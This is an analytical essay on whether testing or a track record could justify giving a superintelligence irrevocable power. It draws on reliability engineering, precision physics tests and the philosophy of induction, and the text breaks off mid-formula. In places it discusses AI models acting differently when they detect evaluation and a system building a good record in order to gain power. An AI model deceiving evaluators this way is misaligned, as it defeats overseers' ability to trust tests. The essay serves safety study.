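# Could a Superintelligence Earn a Track Record as Reliable as Physical Law?

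## The question and the terms it uses

A track record is a history of what a system did, in which circumstances, and whether it succeeded. Regulators check such records before they let a new aircraft carry passengers, and lenders check them before they lend. The laws of physics have the longest and cleanest record that anyone relies on. People rely on gravity every day without checking it first, and bridge designers don't plan for it to change.

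Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards the technology as an extreme danger, sets a slightly higher bar, using the term for AI that substantially beats humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Under either definition, the makers of such a system could not count on out-planning it, and they might never get back some of the power they gave it. The question is what record could justify giving such a system power that people cannot take back, and relying on it as they rely on gravity.

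The standard is less than certainty. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers its own question with no, because a proof concerns a description of the world and the description may be wrong. Ordinary software has no such proof either. People open applications on their phones every day with no guarantee that this will not set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch (an example from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016)), and for practical purposes they are right not to worry. The same paper says it is not obvious that this practical safety extends to a superintelligence, since people have less information about how a program that adapts by learning will eventually behave.

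Deployment means putting a system to real use, which can happen gradually. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no single moment at which general AI arrives, and no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert AI research by itself and the large-scale use of powerful agents. If so, the record can grow as the system's responsibilities grow. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks this helps less than it seems to. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area), he points out that there will still be a first time that such systems can entrench their power irreversibly. He compares this to a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere, where testing one with a tenth of the yield, and then one with two tenths, settles nothing about the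 full-sized bomb. The comparison probably understates the value of gradual deployment, which does produce evidence about the next step whenever that step resembles the last. But the step Byrnes describes differs from all the earlier ones in that it removes people's ability to correct the system.

### A car on a dry track

Byrnes also gives an example that makes most of the technical terms easy to distinguish. A reader had suggested aiming robust engineering at narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hack. Byrnes compared this to a plan that would be fine for vehicles that stay on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. A car might be 99.99% reliable there but 10% or even 0% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He made up these percentages for illustration.

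Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, for a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. The conditions are an important part of the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties reliability to the conditions for which the designers built the system. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system must act. If each trip is a demand, the car on the track has a failure rate of one in 10,000.

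To say how often it will fail in its owner's hands, one needs its operational profile: the mix of situations it meets in real use, with their frequencies. Suppose the owner drives fast in cold rain on 5% of trips, and the car fails on nine in ten of those. The overall failure rate is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.045

or about one trip in 22. That is some 450 times the rate on the track, and nothing about the car has changed.

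Somebody assessing a car can look up how often it rains, but for a language model in open conversation the profile itself is in doubt. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that an assessor can assign a probability to every possible input, but that this gives no reason to think future conversations will follow those probabilities, because what users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies and the design of the interface. A bounded workflow may allow a defensible profile, but running a company for years would not. As Byrnes notes, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, so nobody could have put that task on a list. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a preprint, draws the strict conclusion that a claim of safe general intelligence is ill-posed unless it specifies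 the distribution of tasks, the disturbances allowed and the resources available.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can be written P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct answer or outcome. The inputs may change, as when a car tested only on dry tarmac is driven in rain. The inputs may also stay the same while their relation to the outcome changes, as when invisible ice triples the stopping distance on a bend that looks the same as before, though the driver brakes just as hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses this second case, because familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions. It adds that a difference alone does not establish failure. Repainting the barriers, for example, is a harmless shift. A shift matters if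 it changes something on which safe behaviour depends. If the change is confined to rare but consequential cases, average performance may still look good.

Robustness is staying reliable when conditions differ from those in which the system was trained or tested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it as accuracy under disturbance divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. For Byrnes's car in the rain, the ratio is about 0.1. The paper tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) under milder disturbances, such as failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most of the agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many had trouble with reworded instructions. This pattern would be unusual in mechanical engineering, and it suggests that how difficult a change seems to people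 is a poor guide to whether it will make an agent less accurate.

Writers differ on how reliability relates to robustness. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one part of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. Byrnes objects to treating the two words as synonyms, because he thinks language models are much better at doing a specific thing in a specific situation than at coping with strange situations. The narrower usage suits this question because it keeps the car's two numbers separate. Real systems can also show a gap between the two. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic, whose accuracy seemed high in internal checks, as an example of how hard it is to anticipate all the conditions of deployment.

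### Outputs, conduct and disposition

A record also depends on what the scorers assess. They can score outputs, such as whether the answers were right or the car reached the finish. They can score conduct, which is whether the system stayed within its permissions. Or they can try to establish disposition, which is whether the system would behave well even if it had the chance not to.

An agent's output can easily be correct even when its conduct is unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's customer service agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference unprompted. The caller was the account holder, so nobody was harmed, but an impostor who guessed a reference number could have got past the agent in the same way. To catch such cases, they use a language model to score whole transcripts for breaches of rules,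 such as those requiring the agent to check identity and charge the correct amount. They keep this safety score out of their overall average because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Disposition is harder to establish. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A propensity concerns occasions that have not yet come, so no transcript contains it. The car has no dispositions of this kind, but its driver does. A driver who keeps to the limit whenever a police car is behind may respect the law or may only have noticed the police, and a record compiled entirely by police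 cars would look the same in either case. Some AI models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to a press release for the safety report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The question needs all of this, but it depends mainly on disposition. Good outputs show competence, without which there would be no reason to hand over anything. Good conduct shows that a system respects permissions while somebody can enforce them, but nobody could enforce them once the system had irrevocable power. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. He says the specification and tests for such a system would presumably have to be about its motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions, and that he does not know what that would look like. One might object that "disposition"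 can mean nothing more than good conduct over enough occasions. The objection has force if those occasions include real opportunities to do otherwise, but testers cannot safely offer the opportunity that matters most here, which is irrevocable power.

Greater capability may not be enough to make a system reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks, with a single software setup on each, and they concede that a model that is always right is trivially consistent. A superintelligence might well come close to always giving correct outputs, but that would not show how it acts when it has a choice.

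### Relying on gravity, on a car and on a driver

People say they trust gravity, a car and a driver, but on different grounds. Gravity is a regularity that has no maker or interests and needs no maintenance. A car is an instrument that someone designed for a purpose. Its parts wear out, so its past performance is weaker evidence after 200,000 km, and a mechanic's explanation is also evidence. A driver is a person, who may have reasons to do something the passenger doesn't expect.

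*Trusting Intelligent Machines*, by Andras, Esterle and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of trust that fit these cases fairly well. Inductive trust rests on past experience of the thing acting as expected, whether one's own experience or that of somebody one trusts. Social trust applies when the other party has its own goals and pursues them strategically, so the person deciding whether to trust it must ask what it stands to gain. Moral trust rests on a shared sense of rights and obligations strong enough to override that calculation, and among humans it amounts to a belief that the other person is benevolent.

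People's trust in gravity is purely inductive, and their trust in a car is mostly inductive. Andras and colleagues note that inductive trust has no basis when a machine is new and no one has used it, so early adopters need an explanation of how it works before they use it, in place of experience. A superintelligence with irrevocable power would be new in this sense even if it had served for years under supervision.

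If a superintelligence also has goals of its own, inductive trust is not enough on its own. Andras and colleagues list devices that sustain social trust, including repeated dealings, reputation and the freedom to choose another partner. Each works at least partly because a party that behaves badly faces consequences later. A superintelligence whose power nobody can withdraw would not face them. That leaves moral trust, which Andras and colleagues say computer science has barely explored. A superintelligence may instead have no goals of its own, in which case the car is the better comparison, and they caution that people tend to read social and moral relationships into machines where there are none. But we would need the record to help determine whether the system is more like the car or the driver, so we can't assume the answer when deciding how to interpret the record.

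### Two readings of "comparable to physical law"

A track record as reliable as physical law could mean an equally low failure rate, or an equally good reason to expect success in cases nobody has tested. The two are easy to confuse because physics provides both.

Even in familiar conditions, an average success rate doesn't show how predictable a system's failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5%, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's success depends on the bends, another's on the fog, and two more depend on both in a fairly simple way. For the last two, the pattern is complex if it exists at all. A passenger of the system that has trouble with bends can look at a map and decide whether to get in, but if a system's failures have no pattern, its passenger has only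 the average to go on. Rabanser and colleagues measure a related property, how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. For each task, they take the share p of runs that succeed and compute (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, even though their accuracy is identical.

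A failure rate measured in familiar conditions may be no guide at all to performance in unfamiliar ones. Suppose two cars, one with rain tyres and the other with smooth tyres, have each completed 10,000 trips on a dry track with a single failure. Their records are the same, but only the car with rain tyres would stay on a wet road at speed. Another million dry trips would not reveal this difference, but someone who understands how tread works in the wet could find it by looking at the tyres for a minute.

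Physics provides that kind of knowledge. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that had to work inside the sun's corona. They could not try the component out there first, but they had radiation tests, thermal tests and models that predicted its behaviour, and it worked. With no earlier successes in the corona to count, they based their confidence on laws that hold there as they do in the laboratory, and on a detailed account of how the component's behaviour followed from those laws.

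A good reason to expect success in unseen cases is therefore harder to provide than a low failure rate. Enough trials can in principle establish a low failure rate, though the number needed is daunting at the level of civil aviation, where the target that Rabanser and colleagues cite is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Six conditions make the record of a physical law strong (amount, sameness, variety, indifference to testing, independent scoring and known limits), and more trials of the same kind add only to the amount. But answering the question requires meeting the harder demand, because the first irreversible use of power is an unseen case.

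## Why physical laws are trusted

A law of physics is a general claim about how certain quantities depend on one another. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is the claim that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law's record consists of all the occasions on which somebody could have noticed a departure from the formula. Most of these occasions are unplanned, since people drop cups and cross bridges all day long. They are also coarse. If a cup fell one part in a thousand faster than a plate, nobody would notice. Physicists therefore keep a far smaller record of planned tests, for which they work out beforehand what the law requires and then publish how large a departure their apparatus could have missed. Most of the confidence in the law comes from these planned tests.

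### Three precision tests

If no other force acts on them, all bodies fall at the same rate in a gravitational field, whatever they are made of. Physicists call this the weak equivalence principle, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, depends on it. *MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) reports the final results of a satellite that tested the principle between 2016 and 2018. The satellite carried a hollow platinum-alloy cylinder inside a hollow titanium-alloy one. Both were in free fall around the Earth, and electrostatic forces held them in position relative to each other. If one metal had fallen slightly faster, the forces needed to hold the two cylinders in position would have differed, and the difference would have varied at a frequency that the researchers knew in advance from the satellite's orbit and spin.

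They expressed the result as the Eötvös ratio, which is the difference between the two accelerations divided by their average:

η = 2(a_A − a_B)/(a_A + a_B)

"MICROSCOPE Mission: Final Results of the Test of the Equivalence Principle" reports a fractional difference of −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ between the accelerations of titanium and platinum in free fall. The statistical uncertainty is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the systematic uncertainty 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the result is compatible with zero. If two weights fell a kilometre, a difference as large as the combined uncertainty would put one ahead by about three trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

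A null result means little unless the experimenters can show that they would have detected a real difference and would not have mistaken noise for one. A second instrument on the satellite held two cylinders of the same platinum alloy, which should fall alike under any theory, and it measured a difference of (0.0 ± 1.1) × 10⁻¹⁵. Touboul and colleagues also added artificial violations to their data and checked that the analysis measured them correctly.

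The electron provides an even more exact test. It behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists can calculate the magnet's strength from the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. One term of this laborious calculation involves 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each standing for an integral, according to *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025). *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (Fan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured value of 1.00115965218059(13) in natural units, where the 13 is the uncertainty in the last two digits. To obtain it, the team suspended a single electron in a magnetic field and cooled it to its lowest quantum states. Theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion. The team worked blind to earlier measurements and predictions, so they could not nudge the result towards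 the expected one, even unconsciously.

The new value also agrees with an earlier one. *New Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment and the Fine Structure Constant* (Hanneke and Fogwell, 2008) reports 1.00115965218073(28), measured with a different apparatus at another university. The two values differ by 14 in the final digits, well within their uncertainties. But the teams overlapped and used similar methods, and Fan and colleagues advise against averaging the results because it is hard to tell how correlated their errors are.

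The predicted value in this test depends on the fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The two best measurements of α, one with caesium atoms in Berkeley and one with rubidium atoms in Paris, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations, and Gabrielse and Venanzoni still list the disagreement as open. Presumably at least one laboratory has overlooked an error. Until someone finds it, the comparison of theory with measurement will be about ten times less exact than it could be.

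A law's predictions would change if its constants did, so physicists have looked for drift in those too. A ytterbium ion can absorb light at two frequencies that depend on the fine-structure constant, α, to different degrees, so a change in α would alter their ratio. In *Improved limits on the coupling of ultralight bosonic dark matter to photons*, Filzinger, Dörscher and colleagues (2023) at PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, combined measurements from 2016 to 2022 and found a drift in α of 1.8(2.5) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year, again compatible with zero. In *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026) added a measurement from a new clock in Colorado, which moved the figure to 2.4(2.7) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year.

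The limit became slightly looser, but the evidence arguably improved, because a single clock can repeat the same error for years. Lide and colleagues write that data from fully independent clocks will eventually be crucial for convincingly identifying a real variation. Their own clock is only partly independent, since PTB designed and built its ion trap. Limits on changes in the proton-to-electron mass ratio are weaker. *Improved limits for violations of local position invariance from atomic clock comparisons* (2020) puts the ratio's drift at −8(36) × 10⁻¹⁸ per year. The same paper mentions astronomical observations suggesting that α differs from place to place in the universe, though no laboratory has confirmed this.

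Even at a steady 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year, near the top of the range for α, the constant would have changed by less than one part in a hundred million since the Big Bang. But the clock data cover only ten years, so saying that any drift was steady before then means assuming that earlier history resembled the measured period.

### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies this kind of expectation. An essay in the journal Glass Bead reconstructs his argument. Knowledge of the world starts from observation, but most of it concerns things nobody has observed, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Deduction cannot justify these further claims, because a deductive conclusion contains nothing beyond its premises. Other arguments can reach conclusions that go beyond their premises, but those conclusions may be false even when the premises are true. Adding the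 premise that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, doesn't solve the problem. People know of this uniformity only from past experience, so relying on it for the future assumes what needs to be proved. Settling for probability instead of certainty doesn't help either, because if "probable" means "frequent so far", somebody still has to show that past frequencies will continue.

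Hans Reichenbach argued in 1938 that if any method of prediction works, induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) will too, though he gave up on proving that induction will work. If a clairvoyant made accurate forecasts, people would find out by comparing them with events, and would then trust her next forecast by induction. But his argument covers only the long run, so it doesn't show that induction will work soon enough to help an aircraft designer. Gerhard Schurz has largely repaired this weakness. He recommends recording how well every available method has predicted and using those records to make new predictions. He has proved that someone who does this never predicts much worse than the best method, even over short runs.

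Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, objects that the score depends on what one believes happened. Believers in prophecy can point to reports of prophecies that came true, and Schurz needs rules about which testimony to accept before he can set those reports aside. Pitts adds that a genuine clairvoyant who made only a few forecasts and then retired might never stand out from the lucky guessers. He also discusses Colin Howson's view that people must supply their own inductive assumptions, as prior probabilities, and that probability theory then determines how the evidence should change them. On this view, two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same record.

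None of these replies would satisfy a determined sceptic. This matters less for the question of superintelligence than one might expect, because Hume's argument applies equally to relying on bridges and lifts. Someone who relies on those but cites Hume as a reason not to rely on an AI system needs a further reason for treating them differently.

In *Tracking Track Records* (2000), the philosopher of science Peter Lipton admits that he has no fully satisfying solution to Hume's problem of induction. But he argues that calling a method or an instrument reliable is a physical hypothesis that its output goes together with the state of the world. People can therefore test whether a thermometer is reliable in much the same way they test whether metals expand when heated. Some of these tests are worthless. In a strong test the evidence tracks the conclusion, so if the conclusion had been false,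 the evidence would have been different and the tester would have noticed.

Lipton concedes that this is too simple for a full theory, since a strong argument can still have a false conclusion. It still identifies bad evidence well. Suppose a man calls his thermometer reliable because all its past readings were correct, and calls the readings correct because he trusts the thermometer. He would have said the same about a broken one. Lipton calls this fault self-certification and distinguishes it from checking past readings by some other means, which is legitimate.

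### Neptune and Mercury

The idea of tracking also explains why repeating an observation adds so little evidence. Every raven observed in Britain is black. Lipton points out that if Arctic ravens were white, the cause would be their local environment, and British ravens would still be black. Another thousand black ravens in Britain would therefore be no evidence about the color of Arctic ravens.

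Repetition can improve precision, but only slowly, because averaging n measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and his colleagues tested the equivalence principle to 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the satellite's test was about 1.8 million times finer. To match it by repetition alone, they would have had to run their experiment about 3 trillion times. Even this assumes that their error was entirely random, because averaging doesn't remove an error built into the apparatus.

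Newton's law of gravity gained some of its strongest support from the discovery of Neptune. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by more than a sixtieth of a degree. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law held that far from the sun and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the planet's position from these deviations, as John Couch Adams was doing in England, and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle searched for the planet on 23 September 1846 and found it the same night, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

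A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would have come that close about once in 180 tries. Le Verrier had some luck, since he put the planet much too far from the sun. Still, that one night's observation supported the law more than another year of watching Jupiter would have.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 575 seconds of arc a century relative to the stars (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). By later figures, the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of these. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they named Vulcan. Some reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist, and the discrepancy arose because Newton's law is slightly wrong that close to the sun.

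Nothing in the record of successes distinguished the prediction of Vulcan from that of Neptune. Someone who counted successes in 1859 would have given Vulcan at least as good a chance as Neptune had before its discovery, because the count now included Neptune. Laplace's rule, which converts a run of successes into a probability for the next trial, would have led to the same mistake.

Einstein accounted for the missing 43 seconds in 1915. General relativity implies that an orbit turns, each time the planet goes round, by an extra angle of

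Δφ = 6πGM/[c²a(1 − e²)]

where M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. With about 415 orbits a century, the total is 43 seconds of arc. For Neptune it is less than a thousandth of a second of arc per century, far too little for anyone in 1846 to detect. The same formula therefore explains both where Newton's law fails and why it had succeeded for so long. At the Earth's surface the relevant corrections are of the order of one part in a billion, so bridge designers can go on using Newton's law.

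Before 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match the predictions of Newton's law of gravitation, but they had no general way to work out where else the law would fail. General relativity let them calculate the size of the law's error, even for an orbit nobody had yet observed.

### Successful theories that proved false

Scientists have abandoned many other theories that once made good predictions. Lipton's list of discarded ideas includes the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, phlogiston (a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off), caloric (a fluid that heat was thought to consist of) and the ether. Some philosophers infer from this history that today's theories are probably false too. Their argument is usually called the pessimistic meta-induction, but Lipton prefers "the disaster argument".

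Lipton thinks the failure of past theories is a poor reason to call current ones false. Later theories contradict earlier ones, so the earlier ones would be false even if today's were true. A pessimist could answer that so many failures show scientists to be bad at science, much as repeated falsehoods show a witness to be dishonest or incompetent. Lipton replies that scientists make progress by proposing theories and eliminating those that fail, so even competent scientists on their way to the truth would produce many failed theories. Today's scientists also have more data and better instruments than their predecessors. He does not claim that this makes current theories true.

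This reply is fairly convincing, but a law doesn't have to be true for people to rely on it. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine by assuming that heat was a fluid called caloric. Physicists no longer believe in caloric, but engineers still use Carnot's limit. The physicists who test today's laws don't think those laws are complete. Fan and colleagues point out that the Standard Model does not explain why matter survived the Big Bang or what dark matter is, and Touboul and colleagues note that nobody knows how to turn general relativity into a consistent quantum theory. Physicists test these theories so severely partly because they suspect that the theories fail somewhere.

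Trusting gravity therefore means trusting that the law, if it fails at all, fails only outside the range in which people use it. The pessimists have a stronger case beyond that range, as the search for Vulcan illustrates.

### Nature and opponents

Bridge designers also take for granted that gravity will not change in response to their calculations. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, discussed this assumption in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) using two devils from theology. St Augustine's devil is disorder and human weakness, while the Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win and will bluff to do so. Wiener held that scientists face only the Augustinian devil, because nature may be very hard to understand but does not change to defeat an investigator. A physicist can therefore fail for years and need only one success, whereas a chess player may lose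 after a single mistake because the opponent can exploit it.

An opponent can make a good record almost worthless. A swindler might repay ten small loans so that he can borrow a large sum and disappear with it. An honest borrower would have repaid the ten loans too, so the lender cannot use the repayments to tell the two apart, and an eleventh small loan would not help. Lipton suggests that checking an informant's honesty in some cases may be a guide to other cases, because an informant who would lie in the unchecked cases would also have lied in the checked ones. This reasoning works for a habitual liar but not for the swindler.

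The same problem can arise without malice. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that has worked for decades may stop working because doctors relied on it. Anyone assessing a record therefore needs to know whether the thing under study changes in response to being studied or used, whatever the reason. Electrons don't change in this way, but the physicists who measure them are influenced by their own expectations, so blind measurement is still useful.

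### The six conditions

Lipton lists several faults that weaken inductive arguments, apart from Nelson Goodman's riddle about which regularities we may project onto new cases at all. The evidence may be too sparse or too uniform. The people who collect it may be biased, like assistants who know an ornithologist's theory and show him only the black ravens. The thing under study may be changing, so a person shouldn't infer that he is immortal from having survived every minute so far. The record may also be self-certified. Reversing these faults, and adding the lessons of Wiener's contrast and Mercury's orbit, gives six conditions that make the record of a physical law strong.

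1. Amount: there is a large amount of evidence, both from everyday experience and from measurements fine enough to reveal very small departures.
2. Sameness: the thing observed is the same throughout. Gabrielse and Venanzoni note that all electrons are indistinguishable in the Standard Model, so a measurement of one electron counts as evidence about every other.
3. Variety: the tests differ from one another and are severe, which means that the law would probably have failed them if it were false.
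4. Indifference to testing: the thing behaves in the same way whether or not anybody is testing it or is about to rely on it.
5. Independent scoring: somebody can establish whether a prediction came true without assuming that the law is right, as Galle did when he looked through his telescope.
6. Known limits: people have a theory from which they can work out where the law stops holding.

Even physics does not meet all of these conditions perfectly. The two groups that measured α cannot both be right, the clocks in Germany and Colorado have related hardware, and nobody knows where general relativity itself stops holding. But physicists can address most such gaps by collecting more data, devising different tests and asking a separate laboratory to check the result. It is harder to ensure that the things being tested are all alike and behave the same whether or not they are tested, because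 these are properties of the things themselves. If electrons had differed from one another, or had behaved differently under observation in order to mislead physicists, more careful work might have revealed the problem but would not have removed it.

Meeting one condition very well also does not necessarily make up for failing another. The swindler could repay a thousand small loans, of many kinds and to many lenders, with an honest auditor confirming every payment. His record would then be large, varied and independently scored, but it would still give the next lender no good reason to trust him with the large sum.

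## How much failure-free running a claim of reliability needs

The amount of running seems the easiest of the six conditions for software to meet, because a program can run day and night on as many machines as its owners can afford. The lower the failure rate the tester wants to claim, the more failure-free running the claim needs.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, and each demand is an independent draw from the operational profile. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that a system this bad would rarely have survived, say at most 5% of the time:

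(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. A system that fails more often would pass this test at most one time in twenty, but passing doesn't make it 95% likely that the tested system meets the claim.

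Higher confidence requires more failure-free demands. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) uses a confidence level of 99%, which raises the number needed to about 4,600 for a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and to about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the emergency shutdown software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts had earlier assessed the same software using many kinds of evidence and settled for a claim of one failure in 1,000, although the original requirement was one in 10,000.

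A single failure during the test raises the amount of testing required only from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Repairing the program can add more, because a bad fix can make it worse by any amount, so Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting again from zero. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, similarly warns that every software update to a driverless car may invalidate the experience gathered before it. More kinds of change matter for AI systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change.

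### Laplace's rule

A tester may prefer a probability that this particular system will go on working. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to calculate one. He represented complete ignorance by treating every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the weight on each value of θ becomes (n + 1)θⁿ. The chance of m further successes in a row is the average of θᵐ under those weights:

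∫₀¹ θᵐ(n + 1)θⁿ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 successes, the next demand has a 99.9% chance of success. The chance of another 1,000 successes in a row is only about one half, and the chance of another 99,000 is about 1%. For a 95% chance of no failures, the new run can be only about a nineteenth as long as the old one. If a system has run for a year without failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that it will keep working for about the next 19 days.

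In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found the same even odds for systems that run continuously. In Littlewood's summary, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

As m grows without limit, the chance falls to zero, however large n is. The rule therefore implies that gravity will certainly fail one day, so it must leave out something people know about gravity, and its result alone can't rule out irrevocable power, which has no end date. The rule starts by giving zero probability to a system that never fails, and no number of successes can raise a probability from zero. An assessor with good grounds to start 90% confident that a system will never fail would remain at least 90% confident, after any number of successes, that it would not fail over any future period. Conservative Bayesian inference makes careful use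 of such prior confidence, but the grounds for it have to come from something other than the count of successes.

### What the strictest targets require

Civil aviation regulators require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing not be expected even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the failure rate this requires. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 50:50 rule, testers would need to run the system without failure for 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need over a century, and 95% confidence would take three times as long.

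In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli had already considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the software, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

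They also tried a shortcut, which was to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and then extend the line. In one program, the failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. Even if this rapid improvement continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running, because a bug that rarely causes a failure takes a long time to detect.

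Real debugging shows the same diminishing returns. Littlewood tabulates the testing of a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Total running time grew about twelvefold between those points, while the estimated mean time to failure less than quadrupled.

These results limit what testing can demonstrate before a system enters service, not how reliable engineers can make it. Civil aircraft have been very safe, and Littlewood accepts that their service records bear out the claims engineers made beforehand. Those claims rested mostly on examining the design, with testing in support. A superintelligence might likewise be far more reliable than any test could establish, but the people deciding whether to trust it would need some other way to find out.

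### Whether so strict a target makes sense

For existential risks from general AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousand times stricter than the rate for aviation. They call all such figures speculative and say the right one depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they could do. Showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 342 million years of failure-free running.

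The number looks less extravagant when one converts it into the risk over a century.

| Catastrophes per hour | Failure-free running for a 95% claim | Chance of at least one in a century, one system | The same with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 342 years | 58% | practically certain |
| 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | about 1 in 1,100 | 58% |
| 10⁻¹² | 342 million years | about 1 in 1.1 million | about 1 in 1,100 |

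If a thousand such systems each failed at the rate aviation's standard allows, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within a hundred years. Airlines can tolerate a tiny rate of disasters because each one kills a few hundred people and leaves investigators to find the cause, but an extinction would leave nobody to investigate it.

Delay causes deaths too, and the long debate over driverless cars shows how people weigh those deaths against the risk of deploying too early. RAND, an American research institute, notes that crashes killed roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States. It concludes that certainty about the safety of driverless cars may be out of reach, and that regulators should write rules that can change with the technology, so that people can benefit from it while managing the risks. Koopman and Widen discuss the standard that a driverless car should be no worse than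 a human driver, but add other requirements, including that it should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. The public may want even more. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, though human drivers there kill about ten times as many.

For a catastrophe that happens at most once, the comparison is simple to write down. Waiting is worth its cost if

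Δq × L > C

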